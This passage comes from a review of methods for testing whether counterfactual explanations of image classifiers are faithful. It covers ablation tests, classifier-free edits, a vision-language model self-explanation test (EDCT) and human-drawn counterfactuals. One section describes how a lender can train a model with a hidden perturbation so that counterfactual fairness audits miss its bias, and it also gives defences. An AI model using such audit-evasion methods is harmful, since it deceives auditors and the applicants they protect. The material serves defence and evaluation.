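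In the remaining case, average accuracy did not change, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The tissue edits looked plausible, with some altering the structure of the cells and others mainly the colour. Although the shortcut was known, Delzer and Bender could not work out what had gone wrong, because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge.

The conditions also favoured CFKD because its oracle had learned from images without the planted correlation. A user with a biased dataset would not have such images, although a human expert could replace the oracle. Bender helped to develop both CFKD and the explorer, so the study is not a fully independent test of them.

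Grouping heatmaps was less reliable. It produced usable labels for the cue in five of the nine cases, but in neither of the two that involved gender. Of the 30 unsmiling faces it assigned to the bold-watermark group, only six belonged there. Editing has an advantage when the cue is spread over the whole picture, because a heatmap can show only where the evidence is.

### Check what else influenced the result

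Many explanation methods combine the target classifier with a generator, a text prompt, a second classifier or human labels. An evaluator can test how much one of these components contributes to the explanation by removing or replacing it while keeping the target classifier fixed. A faithful explanation should stay roughly the same in this test, whereas it should change under weight randomisation.

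LD-ViCE kept its flip rate when Varshney and colleagues emptied the text prompt. Farid and colleagues got much the same edits from DVCE using only its robust second classifier, which suggests that the edits depend little on the classifier being explained. Luu and colleagues designed their method to work without a robust classifier, which removes that source of doubt. For human labels, the equivalent check is to swap two of them in the training data, as in the earlier example of "With Pole" and "Track".

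It helps to switch the components on and off separately. In this invented example, an editor makes 100 attempts to turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one:

| Classifier guidance | Text prompt | Edited faces that smile |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 95 |
| On | Off | 30 |
| Off | On | 92 |
| Off | Off | 2 |

The prompt produces nearly all the smiles. If the classifier relies on a watermark, all the edits in the first row might still flip the class, because the guidance could darken the watermark while the prompt adds the smile. A user who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that the classifier detects smiles.

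A component can also be necessary without distorting the explanation. Removing an editor's diffusion model may make it return adversarial noise, which shows only that the editor needs a generator. Replacing the generator with one trained on other images is a better test, because a generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same biased images as the classifier, so the generator itself could have learned the correlation between smiles and bold watermarks.

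Goyal and colleagues claim that region swapping is "faithful by design", and they are right to the extent that it needs fewer outside components than most methods.

### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) make counterfactual edits without a classifier. They object that classifier-guided edits follow the classifier's biases, including its shortcuts, instead of realistic differences in the data. Their method learns from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and separates what the sets have in common from what is specific to each.

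An encoder first turns each image into a vector $w$. A trained network then splits the vector into a common part $c$ and a salient part $s$, which should add up to the original:

$$c+s\approx w$$

The method adds a tumour to a healthy scan $x$ by combining its common part $c_x$ with the salient part $s_y$ of a patient's scan $y$. A generator $G$ then produces the edited image $G(c_x+s_y)$. If both sets of images have features of their own, the method swaps the salient parts.

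The sum alone would allow any split, so He and Gori add two opposing models during training. One predicts from the common part which set an image came from, and the other predicts the salient part from the common part. The splitting network is trained to make both predictions fail. On the brain scans, a simple classifier could then identify the set from the common part 58% of the time, where chance is 50%, and from the salient part 95% of the time. Adding the second opposing model raised the share of edited scans that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class from 63.8% to 93.9%.

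After another step that restores fine detail, the figures were 91.4% for brain scans, 98.1% for blood cells and 86.3% for two retinal diseases. An edit takes a quarter of a second. The classifier in these tests only evaluates the finished pictures and does not affect how the method makes them.

He and Gori call the results model-agnostic explanations. As explanations of a particular classifier, they fail the replacement test by design, because every classifier gets the same edited image. This independence helps a doctor who wants to know how two diseases differ, but not someone who needs to know whether a classifier relies on the colour cast of one hospital's slides, because the method leaves out the classifier's bias.

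The classifier-free method may not avoid shortcuts either. If one hospital supplied most of the patients' scans and left a mark found only on that set, the edit could add the mark along with the tumour, even if the target classifier ignored the mark. The edits therefore describe the data, but a user can still learn something about a classifier by comparing them with edits that it guided. If the guided edit changes only the mark and the classifier-free edit changes both the mark and the tumour, the classifier may not need the tumour.

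### Repeat the search from a slightly different input

Most searches for a counterfactual move in small steps and stop when no nearby step improves the result, so a smaller change than the one they return may exist elsewhere. A user can check for one by altering the input very slightly and running the search again.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a model's owner can exploit this weakness. In their scenario, a lender wants to favour men but has to pass an audit. The auditor generates counterfactuals for rejected applicants and measures the cost, meaning the distance between each applicant $x$ and the counterfactual $\mathcal A(x)$. The lender passes if the average costs for the two groups differ by no more than a threshold $\tau$:

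$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_{\text{women}}\,d\big(x,\mathcal A(x)\big)-\mathbb E_{\text{men}}\,d\big(x,\mathcal A(x)\big)\Big|\le\tau$$

The researchers trained the model together with a small change to the input, $\delta$. For the original data, the counterfactual search gets stuck at distant counterfactuals for both groups, so both appear to need equally large changes. When the lender adds $\delta$ to a man's data, the search starts in a different place and finds a much closer counterfactual. In their illustration, $\delta$ changes the man's age by half a year.

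They tested this with four search methods on a loan dataset and on a dataset that predicts violent crime in communities. On the crime data, counterfactuals found with Wachter and colleagues' method required an average change of 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other group. Adding $\delta$ reduced the second figure to 1.8, about a twentieth. Across all eight combinations of method and dataset, the required change fell by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1, and the models' accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

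A flip test would not detect the manipulation, because the distant counterfactuals do change the model's decision. For the models the researchers checked, these counterfactuals were also only slightly less realistic than those of an unmanipulated model. But the claim that a much smaller change would not have been enough is false.

Adding random noise to the starting point of the search was the best defence Slack and colleagues found. On the crime data, it limited the reduction in distance between an input and its counterfactual to a factor of 1.2, although the model trained under this condition was only 75.3% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the unmodified model. Searching over fewer input features or using a smaller model also weakened the manipulation.

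All of these experiments used tables of numbers and networks with four layers. Some of the results suggest that image classifiers could be even more vulnerable. The manipulation worked better with 99 features than with 7, and better with larger networks. A photograph has far more inputs than either dataset.

But the attack would need changes to work on images. Its training step inverts a matrix with one row and one column for each input value. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, this matrix would have about 23 billion entries, so an attacker would have to use an approximation that Slack and colleagues suggest for larger inputs.

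The search methods differ as well. Following an ordinary image classifier's gradient directly tends to produce adversarial noise, as *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) also found, so image methods usually search through a generator. Many start from random noise, which resembles the best defence. The exhaustive search for the first region swap tries every option, so it cannot get stuck. The 2021 experiments do not show whether someone could train an image classifier to mislead these methods.

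For images, a practical test is to repeat the explanation with different random noise, a slight crop or a small change in brightness. If the results agree, the explanation is at least stable. If they disagree, the method may be unreliable, or the classifier may respond to several features, any one of which is enough to change the class. Running the classifier on every version and checking what each one changed can help show which is the case.

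### Testing a model's explanation of its own answer

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture and then explain its answer. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* automates the removal test for such explanations with a procedure called EDCT.

The procedure first asks the model for an answer, and then for its reasons in the same conversation. A language model extracts the visual concepts that the explanation cites, such as the colour of a traffic light. An image editor changes one concept at a time, for example from yellow to green, and the original model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer. Finally, a language model acts as a judge and gives two scores of 0 or 1. The prediction score is 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and the explanation score is 1 if the new explanation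 acknowledges it. The overall score for an explanation with $k$ concepts is

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{PCS}_i\cdot\mathrm{NCC}_i$$

where PCS is the prediction score, NCC the explanation score, and CCS stands for counterfactual consistency score. A concept counts only if it passes both checks. If an explanation cites three concepts with prediction scores of 1, 1 and 0 and explanation scores of 1, 0 and 1, only the first concept passes both, and the CCS is 1/3.

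The researchers tested five models on 120 pairs of images and questions that they had selected by hand:

| Model | Prediction score | Explanation score | Overall score (CCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct-11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

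Even the best model failed on about a third of the concepts it had given as reasons. These models are now old, so the procedure is more useful than the ranking.

The ranking also depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the concepts and judged the results, but 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did. That difference is as large as Flash's lead over the next-best model. Changing the image editor changed the score by at most 0.03. The paper recommends using the more powerful language model and suggests combining several judges.

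A high score does not prove that the cited concept decided the answer, because the explanation score rewards models for detecting and mentioning the edit. A model that is good at detecting changes can do this even if it produced its original explanation only after choosing the answer. The score can also penalise a model unfairly. If a model recognises a firefighter by the hose and the uniform, "firefighter" is still a reasonable answer after the hose is removed.

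The edits are not always as narrow as the test requires. The language model is told to alter only one element, but one of the sample instructions in its prompt turns a male firefighter into a woman and also replaces the hose with a cello. Changing something the explanation did not mention would be a useful control, because such edits should affect the answer less often if the explanation is faithful.

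### How people explain a classifier's mistakes

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation is convincing. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues instead asked people to make counterfactuals and compared these with ones generated by four algorithms.

Forty-two computer science students edited 50 handwritten digits that a convolutional network had misclassified, and five more edited 30 misclassified doodles. The participants saw the network's label and the correct one, and used a simple drawing tool to "help the program correctly label the image". Half of the digit group were told to make the smallest possible changes.

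People made much larger edits than three of the four algorithms did. Students asked for minimal changes made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than those three algorithms. When the network misclassified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades. Three algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels, and the fourth found no counterfactual for that doodle.

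The human edits also looked more typical of the correct class. The network's average confidence in the correct digit was 0.94 for the human versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' edits of each image before making these comparisons, which may have made the human versions look more typical than the individual drawings were.

They conclude that counterfactual methods should produce larger, more meaningful changes to seem plausible to people. That is reasonable advice for plausibility, but the human edits cannot be used as the correct answers in a test of faithfulness, because the participants knew which mistake the network had made but not how it had made it. They added rotor blades because helicopters have them. If the network had confused the two classes because of a few stray pixels, an edit that removed those pixels would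 have been the more faithful explanation, and people would probably have liked it less.

Approval can still be informative if the study includes a control. Researchers could mix in edits guided by a classifier with random weights and ask participants to rate all the edits without knowing which classifier guided each one. If both kinds receive similar ratings, participants are judging how well the generator draws, and their approval is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the classifier.
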